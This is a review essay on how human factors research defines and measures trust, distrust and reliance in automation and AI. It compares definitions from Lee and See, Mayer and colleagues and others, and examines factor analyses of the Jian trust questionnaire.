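# Trust, distrust, overtrust and undertrust in automation: competing definitions and behavioural measures

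## What is trust in automation, and why did engineers start to study it?

Trust in automation is a research subject within human factors, the study of how people and technical systems work together. It concerns people who depend on automatic equipment for part of a job, such as pilots with an autopilot, operators of power stations and chemical plants, air traffic controllers and, more recently, users of AI systems. Researchers study how these people come to depend on the equipment, how often they check it and when they override it, and have used the word "trust" for several different parts of that process. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, found that after decades of work the field still had "no consensual definition of trust".

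Most of the difficulties appear even with one operator and one machine, such as a dairy worker supervising a controller that heats milk to a set temperature and holds it there. A display shows her the temperature and the position of the steam valve. The controller nearly always works. Every few minutes she can leave it alone, check it, or switch to manual and run the heater herself. Checking takes her away from other work, and manual control takes most of her attention. Leaving the controller alone takes no effort, but if it has failed, badly heated milk goes on to the filling line.

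### Supervisory control and the job of watching

Engineers call her job supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) gave the term a strict sense in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, at the end of a workshop for the US National Research Council. In this sense, a person sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it from time to time and receives information from it, while the computer closes the control loop by reading the sensors and moving the valves without waiting for her. The name comes from an analogy with a supervisor of staff, who gives general directions and gets summaries back.

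The work repeats five steps: plan, instruct, monitor, intervene and learn. In the dairy, the operator plans the day's batches, enters the temperature, watches, steps in if something looks wrong, and uses what she has learned to plan the next run. She watches and makes small adjustments at very short intervals, while learning changes the plan only over long ones. Sheridan and Hennessy held that no supervisor can be aware of everything in the system at once, because it is complex and acts partly on its own. The operator therefore has to accept what she does not check.

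In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that people still have this job because of how designers work. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates everything he can and leaves the operator whatever he could not work out how to automate, "an arbitrary collection of tasks". In practice, the operator has to monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone who can.

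Taking over manual control is hard. Manual skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent a year watching may overshoot the target like a beginner. She also lacks up-to-date knowledge of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who must act at once doesn't have that time. She also needs more skill than usual, because she takes over when something is wrong with the plant.

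Bainbridge also argued that people cannot reliably monitor automation. Studies of vigilance had found that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called the monitor's job "an impossible task" because the company installed the computer to make decisions faster and on more variables than a person can, so the operator cannot verify those decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough for the task in the first place, it is unclear what the operator should judge by.

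Automatic control can also hide a problem by compensating for it. As scale builds up inside the dairy's heater, the controller opens the steam valve a little further each hour, which keeps the temperature on target until the valve is fully open. An operator who reads only the temperature sees nothing wrong until it is too late for a gentle correction.

These arguments are not equally well supported. The half-hour limit comes from experiments in which almost nothing happened, so it may not apply to a dairy operator who has other things to do. Bainbridge cited no study for the claim that matters most to research on trust, that operators will not effectively monitor equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. The claim is plausible, but later researchers had to test it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) still starts from *Ironies of Automation* and repeats its more general point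 that monitoring cannot be unskilled work, because an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for.

### How trust entered the engineering

Engineers cannot predict from a controller's reliability alone when an operator will check it or switch it off. Sheridan and Hennessy argued that her behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems to her, whatever its real quality. If she does not trust it, she may spend much extra time checking low-level functions, and beyond some point she will prefer to do the job herself. A measure of trust would therefore help engineers predict what operators do. Sheridan and Hennessy expected novices to distrust a new system, but they also knew of a 1982 study with contrary results. Fairly inexperienced operators in that study sometimes handed a task to a computer algorithm despite readily available evidence that they could do it better and faster themselves.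 Workshop participants called for a theory of trust but did not develop one.

*Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003), a literature review for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, traces the empirical research to Neville Moray's group at Toronto, and especially to Bonnie Muir's doctoral work. In papers of 1987 and 1994, Muir applied theories of trust between people to machines. One of these theories, by Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, describes how trust develops in close relationships. It starts with predictability (the partner does the same thing again), moves to dependability (the partner has a reliable character) and ends in faith (the partner will act well in situations that have not yet come up). The dairy operator would first observe that the heater held its temperature yesterday, then judge that it is a good controller, and finally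 be convinced that it will work with a product it has never processed.

The transfer of the idea of trust from people to machines worked up to a point. When Muir's operators said that they trusted a machine, they mostly meant that they expected it to do its job competently, which is a narrower idea than trust in a spouse. Kelly and colleagues report that Muir and Moray also found that distrust could spread from one part of a machine to another. A bad display on a pump lowered people's trust in the pump's control system, which was working well, but not their trust in similar, independent equipment. An operator who distrusts a good controller in this way may check and override it unnecessarily.

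In the early 1990s Lee and Moray added the operator's confidence in her own skill, which, along with her trust in the machine, affects whether she leaves a task to the automation. Their equations predicted when operators of a simulated plant would take over manual control and, according to Kelly and colleagues, accounted for more than 80 per cent of the variance in some cases. Operators began each session with a certain level of trust, which only their one or two most recent experiences then changed. Trust had become what psychologists call an intervening variable, a quantity inside the person that links the plant's behaviour to her actions. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from her answers to questions or from her actions.

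In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley turned from the state of mind to the ways in which automation gets used, well or badly. They distinguished four:

- Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off.
- Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions.
- Disuse is neglect or underuse, and false alarms are a common cause.
- Abuse is the work of designers and managers, who automate functions without due regard for what this does to human performance.

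Abuse is close to Bainbridge's complaint about leftover tasks, and Parasuraman and Riley thought that it could promote both misuse and disuse.

A numerical example illustrates their explanation of disuse. Suppose that the dairy's heater fails in one batch out of 1,000, and that its alarm catches 99 per cent of failures and goes off wrongly in 1 per cent of good batches. The alarm is right about 99 per cent of batches, but over 1,000 batches it will give about one true warning and ten false ones. When it goes off, the chance of a real fault is therefore roughly one in eleven. If designers set the threshold without considering how rare the fault is, the operator will learn to ignore the alarm.

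Lee and See's long review, *Trust in Automation* (2004), brought earlier research together. It opens with two accidents in which crews relied on automation. Pilots left the autopilot in charge as it flew an Airbus A320 into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. It also describes paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. The review defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" where the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers now quote this definition more than any other. The agent may be a machine or another person. The review distinguishes this attitude from reliance, a behaviour that trust guides but does not fully determine.

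### What the word runs together

The dairy's controller holds the right temperature in 998 batches out of 1,000. This reliability is part of its trustworthiness, whether or not anyone knows about it. Kelly and colleagues similarly treat reliability as a property of the automation and trust as a property of the human. However, Sheridan observed that some papers treat trustworthiness as an objective feature of the machine, while others use the word for the user's opinion.

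The operator believes that the controller fails in about one batch out of 50. This is a belief about the system, and it overestimates the failure rate by a factor of ten.

Willingness to depend on a controller is different from belief about how it will perform. The operator might agree to leave the heater alone for a whole shift when the milk is going into cheese but refuse when it is going into infant formula, because she has more to lose, even though her belief about the controller is the same.

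An operator relies on automation, in the broad sense, when she leaves the controller on automatic. She may do so without trusting it, or trust it and still not rely on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and mean to use it but do not have time to engage it. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She connected this with the importance of skill to the operators and the boredom of a job that consists only of watching, though an observer might attribute it to low trust.

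Compliance means responding to a signal, as when an alarm sounds and the operator diverts the milk. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, separated compliance from reliance, which has a narrower meaning in work on warning systems: taking no action while the alarm is silent. After a month of false alarms, the operator may well ignore the alarm but still take silence as proof that all is well, which is low compliance with high reliance. Use of these terms has drifted, and *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* presents reliance as a "cognitive state" during the alarm's silence rather than as inaction.

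Monitoring means finding out how the controller is performing, for example by reading a thermometer that does not depend on it. The operator can do this every minute while leaving the heater on automatic all day, so she can rely on the controller heavily and still monitor it closely. A glance at the thermometer counts as monitoring only if she takes in the reading. As Bainbridge pointed out about the log, an operator can copy down the temperature without noticing it.

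In 2019, Sheridan defined trust as a propensity to accept vulnerability and use the automation anyway, which researchers can measure by what people say they intend to do or by what they physically do. This definition merges a disposition, a stated intention and an act, though the dairy operator could score high on one and low on another.

### Ten minutes without a look

Suppose the operator does not look at the temperature display for ten minutes. She may trust the controller, meaning that she expects it to do its job and sees no need to check. She may also be overtrusting it, but an observer can't tell without knowing how well the controller works. Ten minutes is a long time to go without checking if the heater drifts every hour, but not if it has run all year without a fault.

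The operator may be complacent, if that means she checks less often than she should, but then someone has to say how often she should check. Moray objected to the charge of complacency on this ground. Kelly and colleagues agree with him, because it is rational to check a highly reliable system less often, and even the best possible schedule of checks will miss some faults, so a missed fault does not prove that the operator was careless.

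She may also be busy. If the filling line jammed in the first minute, she may have wanted to check the heater the whole time but been too busy to do it. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) describes supervisory work as swinging from "light and boring" to "extremely demanding", and her ten minutes could be either. In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Wang and Pinto (2023) list trust, workload, vigilance and boredom as hidden states of the operator that are useful in engineering models but hard to define precisely or measure directly. Any of the four could keep her from looking at the display.

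## What do the main definitions of trust say, and where do they conflict?

Whether the dairy operator shows trust by going ten minutes without looking at the display also depends on how trust is defined. Depending on the researcher, trust may mean what she expects of the controller, how she regards it, what she is willing to risk on it, or what she chooses to do. On an ordinary shift these go together, so the choice of definition hardly matters. They diverge when her conduct has causes other than the merits of the machine, such as a manager's order or the size of the possible loss.

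### Trust as an expectation

Lee and See quote two definitions from Barber, who wrote about trust between people in 1983. The first is the "expectation of technically competent role performance". The second is the expectation that people with a duty of care will put the interests of others before their own. A patient who thinks a surgeon is skilful but too fond of operating may trust him in the first sense but not the second. Muir drew on Barber to define trust in machines as an expectation too, and borrowed stages of trust from Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, who in 1985 related trust to the "subjective probability" that a person assigns to future events.

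The natural way to measure trust of this kind is to ask the operator how many of the next 100 batches the controller will heat properly, and then count. No other definition is as easy to check against what happens, but an expectation amounts to trust only if the person wants the expected thing to happen. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. His staff don't tell him anything because they can predict perfectly how he will react.

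### Trust as an attitude

Lee and See define trust as an attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals. They place this attitude within a sequence described by the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Information and experience form a person's beliefs, and her attitude is "an affective evaluation of beliefs", meaning that it includes how she feels about them. The attitude inclines her to an intention, which turns into behaviour if circumstances allow. Lee and See put trust at the attitude stage because workload, self-confidence and awareness of the situation all affect the later stages. If researchers defined trust as the behaviour, an operator too busy to switch the automation on would count as distrusting it.

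This is a good argument against defining trust as an act, but it does less to separate an attitude from an expectation. An attitude *that* something will happen sounds much like a belief that it will. To show a difference, a researcher would need two operators who both forecast one failure in 500 batches, one at ease with the controller and the other uneasy. Most questionnaires are too coarse to detect that difference. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, point out that researchers often combine questions about trusting an AI system with questions about whether it is reliable. They doubt that separating the two is desirable, although they report that people's ratings of a system's ability do not correlate perfectly with their ratings of trust. Something besides judged ability therefore affects the trust ratings, and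 a person's general readiness to trust may be part of it.

### Trust as willingness to be vulnerable

Mayer and colleagues, writing about managers and employees, define trust as a willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party". The person who trusts is willing because she expects the other to do something that matters to her. By this definition, a supervisor who is willing to hand an important account to an employee already trusts him. When she hands it over, she takes a risk, which Mayer and colleagues treat as an outcome of trust. To find out whether she trusts him, a researcher would ask what she would agree to, preferably with a real account on offer, because she risks nothing by agreeing to a hypothetical.

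Later authors classify this definition as an intention, but the boundary between intention and attitude is unclear, since Mayer and colleagues call the willingness "such an attitude" when they discuss risk. They also limit the definition to a party whom the trusting person perceives as acting "with volition". In their example, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather, because the weather is not a party. The dairy operator can therefore trust her controller only if she perceives it as having some kind of will. Anyone who applies the definition to machines has to drop this restriction or show that users perceive volition in them. Everett and colleagues mention a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". That result shows that people talk about AI differently from the moon, but not that they think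 AI has a will.

The definition's final clause requires the willingness to hold "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". On the natural reading, a person trusts if she would still depend on the other party with no means of checking up on it. A dairy operator who will leave the heater alone only if she has an independent thermometer does not meet this condition. An operator who would leave it alone without the thermometer does meet it, even if she reads the thermometer every five minutes because the company insists. If a third operator never checks because the plant has no thermometer, an observer learns nothing about her trust. The clause concerns the ability to monitor and does not limit how much a trusting person monitors, so a monitoring rate alone cannot show whether someone trusts in this sense.

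Mayer and colleagues expect trust and monitoring to be connected. They cite Strickland's 1958 analysis, which held that low trust leads to more surveillance, and Kruglanski's suggestion that employees who notice the surveillance may interpret it as distrust and retaliate. Heavy control also makes it harder to judge whether an employee can be trusted, because a manager cannot tell whether someone who behaves well under close watch is honest or just careful. In this account, monitoring is an effect of low trust and sometimes a cause. Authors who define trust as reduced monitoring make that effect part of the definition.

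### Trust as a choice in a game

Economists wanted a measure that did not depend on what people say. In the Trust Game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in 1995, two players each start with 10 dollars. The sender passes some amount *s* to the receiver, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver chooses an amount *r* to return. The sender ends with 10 − *s* + *r* dollars and the receiver with 10 + 3*s* − *r*. Researchers measure the sender's trust by "how much the trustor gives to the trustee", in the words of Everett and colleagues, and the receiver's trustworthiness by the amount returned.

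A receiver who cares only about his own money returns nothing, so a sender who expects that should send nothing. Yet every dollar sent makes the pair two dollars richer. If the sender expects to get back a fixed share *q* of the tripled money, she expects 3*qs* in return for sending *s* dollars, which is a gain if *q* is above one third. If she cares only about her average earnings, she should send all 10 dollars when she expects a share of 0.4, and nothing when she expects 0.3. A transfer of 5 dollars must therefore reflect something besides her expectation, perhaps caution or a sense of fairness, so it can't be read as half as much trust as a transfer of 10.

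The size of a transfer may also reflect generosity, so the game doesn't separate trust from cooperation. Sending money is cooperative because it makes the pair better off. A generous sender who passes 5 dollars to a stranger and expects nothing back is cooperating without trusting him. A selfish sender would pass everything to a man she thought was a thief if a binding contract forced him to return half. Mayer and colleagues make a similar distinction between trust and cooperation, though they were discussing workplaces. In their example, an employee works smoothly with a colleague he doesn't trust, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming him. The employee looks trusting, but he has little to fear. An experimenter can't tell from the size of a transfer which of these cases she is observing. She could estimate generosity by running a second version in which the receiver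 can't return anything, but a score from the ordinary game still includes it.

Some researchers have used an AI system as the receiver in the trust game. Everett and colleagues object that such a system is unlikely to value money as people do, so a sender who realises this is guessing how its developers built it to divide the money. She also has less reason to be generous to it, so if she sends it less than she would send a person, the difference may have nothing to do with trust.

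### Trust in layers

In a 2015 review of research on automation, Hoff and Bashir divided trust by its source. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation in general. Situational trust varies with circumstances such as workload and what is at stake, and learned trust comes from what the person knows about the particular system. To separate the three, a researcher has to measure the same people repeatedly. Trust that stays the same for one operator across machines and settings is dispositional, while a change that follows a system's record of faults is learned.

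Mayer and colleagues describe a similar "propensity to trust", a stable trait that has most of its effect before a person knows anything about the other party. The propensity to trust automated technology seems to be partly separate from the propensity to trust people. Everett and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.45 between the two in England, and weaker correlations in Germany and Singapore. In the English data the two share about a fifth of their variance, so how readily someone trusts other people only weakly predicts how readily they will trust a new machine.

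The layers describe where trust comes from but don't define it. Trust can have dispositional and learned parts whether it is defined as an expectation or a willingness, so a layered account also needs one of the other definitions.

### One clinician under five definitions

A hospital requires its radiologists to order a follow-up test whenever a diagnostic aid marks a scan as suspicious. One radiologist always complies. She believes the aid classifies about nine in ten scans correctly, matching her own record. She also thinks it leads to too many frail patients having biopsies that do them more harm than good, and she would often overrule it if the rule were removed. She generally likes new technology.

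If trust means expecting technical competence, she trusts the aid. Barber's other expectation, that the trusted party will put its own interests aside, is harder to apply because the aid has no interests. She might still doubt that the hospital bought it to benefit patients.

The clinician trusts the aid weakly at best under Lee and See's definition, because her goal is her patients' welfare and she does not think the aid, though accurate, helps much with that. She does not trust it under the definition by Mayer and colleagues, since she would rather not depend on it and does so because of the rule. If the hospital also takes the blame for errors, following the aid hardly makes her vulnerable, and her case becomes the same as that of the employee with the powerful manager.

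Scoring her actions the way experimenters score the Trust Game would indicate complete trust, because she follows every recommendation. But she has no choice, and a sender in the game who had to pass on the 10 dollars would provide no data on trust either. Researchers therefore cannot infer trust from an act without first establishing that the person was free to do otherwise, which is often hard to do at work. Under the layered account, she has high dispositional trust and low learned trust in this aid, but the account gives no rule for combining them.

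Everett and colleagues advise policymakers not to treat the use of AI as evidence that the public trusts it. This radiologist's case clearly supports that advice, because a colleague who follows the same rule but admires the aid would leave the same record.

### Weighing the attitude against the risk

Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, tried to reconcile the two definitions that AI researchers cite most: Lee and See's, which treats trust as an attitude, and Mayer and colleagues', which treats it as a willingness. They give the example of a driver who says she trusts her navigation system but stays on her usual road in rush hour. In their view, her words and actions are consistent because her words express an attitude and her actions an intention. They call the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and keep "trust" for the intention. In their account, a person decides whether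 to trust by weighing perceived trustworthiness against perceived risk.

In this model, perceived risk has an unusual meaning: it covers whatever the person thinks will happen if she manages without the system, including good outcomes. Suppose the driver is sure that her usual road will get her to work 5 minutes early. She thinks the suggested route has a 60 per cent chance of getting her there 20 minutes early and a 40 per cent chance of making her 10 minutes late, which averages out to 8 minutes early. A driver who goes by averages will trust the system, and one who must not be late will not, even though both have the same opinion of it.

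The model distinguishes perceived trustworthiness from trust, which explains how a person can think well of a system and still decline to use it. For Wisniewski and colleagues, someone who answers the questionnaire item "To what degree do you trust the AI?" reports perceived trustworthiness. To measure trust in their sense, researchers have to look at use, after ruling out causes such as workload that might keep a willing person from using the system.

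Wisniewski and colleagues find that the two older definitions agree, but this is partly because they reinterpret one of them. Mayer and colleagues wrote that a person decides whether to act by comparing her *trust* with the perceived risk. Wisniewski and colleagues quote this sentence but insert "perceived trustworthiness" as the meaning of "trust", so that the person weighs the risk before she trusts, instead of afterwards, when she decides whether to act. If the stakes rise and the driver stays on her usual road, Mayer and colleagues can say that she trusts the system as much as before but no longer acts on that trust, whereas in the newer model she no longer trusts it.

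The radiologist is a harder case. Wisniewski and colleagues count every attitude that does not involve the system as perceived risk. That would seem to include her expectation of a reprimand if she breaks the hospital's rule by going against the aid. Following the aid then looks better than the alternative, so the model classes her choice as a decision to trust. Mayer and colleagues would call the same conduct cooperation without trust. Treating the rule as an outside constraint, like workload, would avoid this result, but the model has no test for telling a constraint from a risk. The model also leaves out checking. It treats trust as a decision without degrees, so a driver who compares each turn with a paper map and a driver who never checks have both decided to trust.

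### Belief, intention and action

In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 65 papers published between 2012 and mid-2022, selected from 1,697 search results. They found that researchers used the same terms to mean different things, and sorted the terms into three levels following the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of practical reasoning: beliefs (what a person takes to be true of the system), intentions (what she has decided to do) and actions (what she does).

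At each level they compare the person with the system's actual trustworthiness and give a match its own name. "Appropriate trust" is a match of belief:

trust(belief) = actual trustworthiness

"Well-placed trust" is a sound intention, and "justified trust" is a sound action. Their example is a driver called Mary, who doubts her GPS but intends to use it on an unfamiliar route. Her intention is sound but her belief is wrong, because the GPS works well. If she recognises a landmark halfway there and switches the GPS off because she thinks it is poor, her action is unsound too. If she instead doesn't know the way and keeps following the GPS despite her doubts, her action is sound even though her belief is still wrong.

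With these labels, researchers who disagree about Mary can find out whether they disagree about facts or about words. But the mapping has no separate level for attitudes. In discussing measurement, Mehrotra and colleagues group attitudes with beliefs as things that researchers find out by asking, which removes the distinction between the two on which Lee and See built their definition. The level of intention is also broader than the willingness described by Mayer and colleagues. Mary doubts the GPS but intends to use it because some guidance is better than none. The mapping counts this intention as well-placed trust, whereas Mayer and colleagues list a lack of alternatives among the reasons people cooperate without trust. The mapping gives the radiologist three entries (a favourable belief, an intention to obey and an act of obedience) but does not specify which of them a hospital should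 look at.

Researchers measured different kinds of trust in the same 65 papers. Nearly 40 per cent of the papers used what people said, about 26 per cent used behaviour and nearly 20 per cent used both, while the rest ran no user study of this kind. Mehrotra and colleagues add that the behavioural studies rest on the assumption that people who rely on a system more often also trust it more.

### The definitions in use in 2025 and 2026

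Researchers still use all of the older definitions. In a 2026 review of the field, Everett and colleagues give the willingness to be vulnerable as the most common understanding of trust in psychology, and Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude as one of those cited most for AI. The review's own glossary combines the two, defining "attitudinal trust" as an attitude that reflects a willingness to rely on something under uncertainty. Everett and colleagues distinguish this from perceived trustworthiness and from "trusting behaviour". The scheme of Mayer and colleagues is also still in use. Everett and colleagues cite a 2025 chatbot study by Lalot and Bertram, in which the ability, benevolence and integrity that users perceived formed a single factor of trustworthiness, which in turn influenced trust.

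Barber's two expectations reappear in Everett and colleagues' distinction between performance trust, which concerns whether a system does its job, and moral trust, which concerns whether it is ethical and sincere. In a preprint they cite, covering 20 AI systems, performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust for systems such as Google Maps, while morality was the stronger indicator for systems such as autonomous killer drones. A questionnaire about competence alone would therefore miss much of what people object to in the drones. Some philosophers reject the idea of trusting AI altogether, arguing that trust requires a partner with motives and that people merely rely on AI. Everett and colleagues reply that people still treat AI as something they can trust, so psychologists can reasonably study that trust whether or not it makes philosophical sense.

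The mixture is clearest in the questionnaires. Everett and colleagues list twelve, with 3 to 40 items each. One asks people to estimate what percentage of the time a robot will "function successfully", which is an expectation. Another includes "I trust the system", which reads like an attitude. A third includes a statement that the user believes the AI system rather than herself when she is unsure of a result, which comes close to a willingness to depend on it. Everett and colleagues accept all these meanings as trust and ask researchers to say which one they have measured. Until researchers do, two papers that both report a rise in trust may have measured different things, and readers have to check the questionnaire items to find out.

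## Is distrust the opposite of trust, its absence, or a separate state?

The most widely used trust questionnaire includes items on whether people are confident in a system and whether they think it is deceptive. If distrust is just low trust, a researcher can reverse the deception score and average it with the rest to get a single trust score. If distrust is a separate state, that average mixes two quantities, and people with the same score may treat the system very differently.

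### Three accounts of distrust

In the simplest account, distrust is the low end of a single trust scale. When the dairy operator's controller starts to drift, each badly heated batch makes her expect less of it and worry more about it, and one falling score captures both changes well. But the scale doesn't distinguish an operator who keeps the heater on manual because she started this morning and knows nothing about the controller from one who does so because it spoiled three of his batches last week. Both get a low score, although she needs information and he needs the controller repaired.

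Some versions of the trust–distrust scale add a neutral zone in the middle, where a person neither trusts nor distrusts but looks for evidence. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, describe this as a response to findings that trust and distrust can coexist. The zone accommodates newcomers, but it would also include operators with strong reasons both to trust and to distrust.

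Writing about organisations, Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998) treated distrust as a separate dimension from trust. They defined it as "confident negative expectations regarding another's conduct". In their account, trust comes from expecting beneficial acts and distrust from expecting harmful ones. Someone with low trust lacks hope and confidence, while someone with high distrust is wary and vigilant. By these definitions, the newcomer at the dairy is low on both, and her colleague is low on trust and high on distrust. Someone high on both pursues the opportunities in a relationship while monitoring the risks. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) give the example of a person who lets a chatbot write poems but always double-checks its scientific references.

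A one-dimensional account can handle that example by rating each task separately, with high trust for poems and low trust for references. A single task repeated many times is a harder case for that account. Suppose the operator knows that her controller heats 998 batches in 1,000 properly. She can be confident about the next batch and also about 86 per cent sure that at least one of the next 1,000 will go wrong, since 1 − 0.998^1000 ≈ 0.86. She therefore has good reason both to leave the controller on and to keep checking it.

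For any single batch, though, the two expectations can't vary separately. If the milk comes out either good or bad, being 90 per cent confident of a good batch means being 10 per cent confident of a bad one, so the second dimension adds nothing. The definition also fits people better than machines. Lewicki and colleagues include a tendency to attribute "sinister intentions" to the other party, and Paaßen and colleagues object that applying this to AI would mean treating the system as a human-like agent.

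*Trust, Untrust, Distrust and Mistrust* (Marsh and Dibben, 2005) keeps trust and distrust on one scale but names its parts. In its computational model, an agent's trust in a partner for a given task is a number between −1 and 1, and the agent cooperates only if that number exceeds a threshold, which depends partly on the risk. A number below zero is distrust, an expectation that the partner will work against the agent. A number above zero but below the threshold is "untrust", meaning the agent has some trust, but not enough for this task. "Mistrust" is trust that turned out to be misplaced, so it describes past trust rather than a current level on the scale.

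"Untrust" describes the operator who will leave the heater on automatic for cheese but not for infant formula. She has a fairly good opinion of the controller, so it would be odd to call her attitude distrust. The terms fit less well when an operator leaves the heater on automatic but reads an independent thermometer every few minutes, because the threshold only separates cooperating from not cooperating. There is also no obvious term for an operator's view of a worn-out controller, which is likely to ruin the milk but isn't working against anyone.

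Not all authors distinguish distrust from mistrust and undertrust. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) treats "mistrust" as a synonym for distrust, and some researchers say "distrust" when they mean undertrust, which is less trust than the system warrants.

### The Jian scale and its distrust items

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a questionnaire on trust in automation in 2000. They had people rate how closely various words related to trust and to distrust, used cluster analysis to group the words, and derived twelve statements from the groups. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five statements are about distrust and cover whether the system is deceptive or underhanded, whether the respondent is suspicious or wary of it, and whether it will do harm. The other seven are about trust and include "I am confident in the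 system".

Jian and colleagues had people rate words for trust and for distrust, found correlations of −0.95 to −0.96 between the two sets of ratings, and concluded that trust and distrust are ends of one continuum. But these ratings measure what the words mean, and a person can have two feelings whose names are near opposites. A patient waiting for a test result, for example, can feel both hope and fear.

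Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database (2025), an online collection of questionnaires about human–robot interaction, found further problems. Jian and colleagues did not report how they turned the words into statements, and it is unclear whether they tested the statements. The reviewers also considered the choice of the number of factors non-standard, and thought the clusters behind it seemed to match those for trust between humans. That may be why the scale includes an item on whether a machine is underhanded.

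The distrust items make up five twelfths of the usual score. To combine them with the trust items, a researcher subtracts each distrust rating from 8 and averages all twelve numbers. A user who relies on the system all day and watches it closely might average 6 on the trust items and 6.8 on the distrust items, which gives a combined score of (7 × 6 + 5 × 1.2) / 12 = 4. A newcomer who has no opinion yet might average 2 for trust and 1.2 for distrust, which gives (7 × 2 + 5 × 6.8) / 12, also 4. If such users exist, the combined score does not distinguish between them.

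### What the factor analyses found

Factor analysis estimates how many unobserved quantities would account for the pattern in people's answers. If distrust is only low trust, a single factor should explain all twelve items, with the distrust items negatively related to it. Spain and colleagues tested this with automation in 2008 and found two related factors. *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version* reports the same result for a Chinese translation, with two factors fitting best in samples of 310 and 508 adults.

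Scharowski and colleagues ran the largest test with AI systems, showing short videos to 1,485 people in the United States. Each person saw one video of a chatbot and one of an automated car, and one system worked well while the other failed. The faulty chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the faulty car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, participants filled in the Jian scale with "AI" in place of "system".

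The researchers judged each model by three standard measures of fit. RMSEA and SRMR measure error, so lower is better, and the cut-offs were 0.06 and 0.08. For CFI, higher is better, and the cut-off was 0.95. The one-factor model missed all three cut-offs, with an RMSEA of 0.157, an SRMR of 0.085 and a CFI of 0.887. The model with separate factors for trust and distrust fit the answers clearly better, with values of 0.103, 0.051 and 0.952, but its RMSEA was still well above the cut-off, so it isn't a good description either.

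Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70. Random error in the answers weakens correlations, but a standard correction for the reliability of the two scores (0.94 and 0.88) strengthens this one only to about −0.77. Positive feelings correlated more strongly with trust (0.41) than with distrust (−0.17), while negative feelings correlated more strongly with distrust (0.46) than with trust (−0.32).

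The group averages suggest a simpler answer. The last column of this table gives the reversed distrust score, which should equal the trust score if trust and distrust are exact opposites.

| Video | Trust | Distrust | Distrust reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, correct answers | 4.57 | 2.31 | 5.69 |
| Chatbot, wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 | 3.19 |
| Car, safe driving | 4.10 | 2.90 | 5.10 |
| Car, apparent failure to slow | 2.06 | 4.95 | 3.05 |

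The reversed distrust score is 1.0 to 1.2 points higher than the trust score in every row. People were less ready to call an AI system deceptive than to withhold confidence from it, whether it had worked or failed. Apart from that gap, the two averages moved together. For the car, failure lowered trust by 2.04 points and raised distrust by 2.05. The videos never changed one average without the other, so the evidence for two factors comes from differences between individual respondents.

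*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, a 2025 paper from Australia, draws a more cautious conclusion from similar results. In each of its two studies, 270 people read short stories about AI applications such as a self-driving car and a medical app. The answers again formed two factors, but one item, about being wary of the system, initially loaded on both (0.40 and 0.48). In the second study it fitted better with distrust. The researchers could not rule out a broader trust factor above the two, and they continued to use a single average. They also developed a short form whose three items are all about confidence, reliability and trust, so it cannot show whether someone has high trust and high distrust at the same time.

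Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, used data from earlier experiments to compare the Jian scale with a 2017 scale by Chancey and colleagues. Their multilevel analysis separated differences between people from changes in one person's repeated answers, which an ordinary factor analysis combines. They found distinct trust and distrust factors in the Jian scale. The Chancey scale, which follows Lee and See's framework, had three factors: performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). The two scales were only weakly related, so researchers who use different scales may both report "trust" while measuring mostly different things. This is arguably a bigger problem for the field than the number of factors in either scale.

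### How wording can produce a second factor

All five distrust items in the Jian scale describe something bad, and all seven trust items describe something good. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which raises their ratings on both sets, whereas real trust would raise one and lower the other. The items can then split into two groups even if everyone's attitude lies on a single line from distrust to trust.

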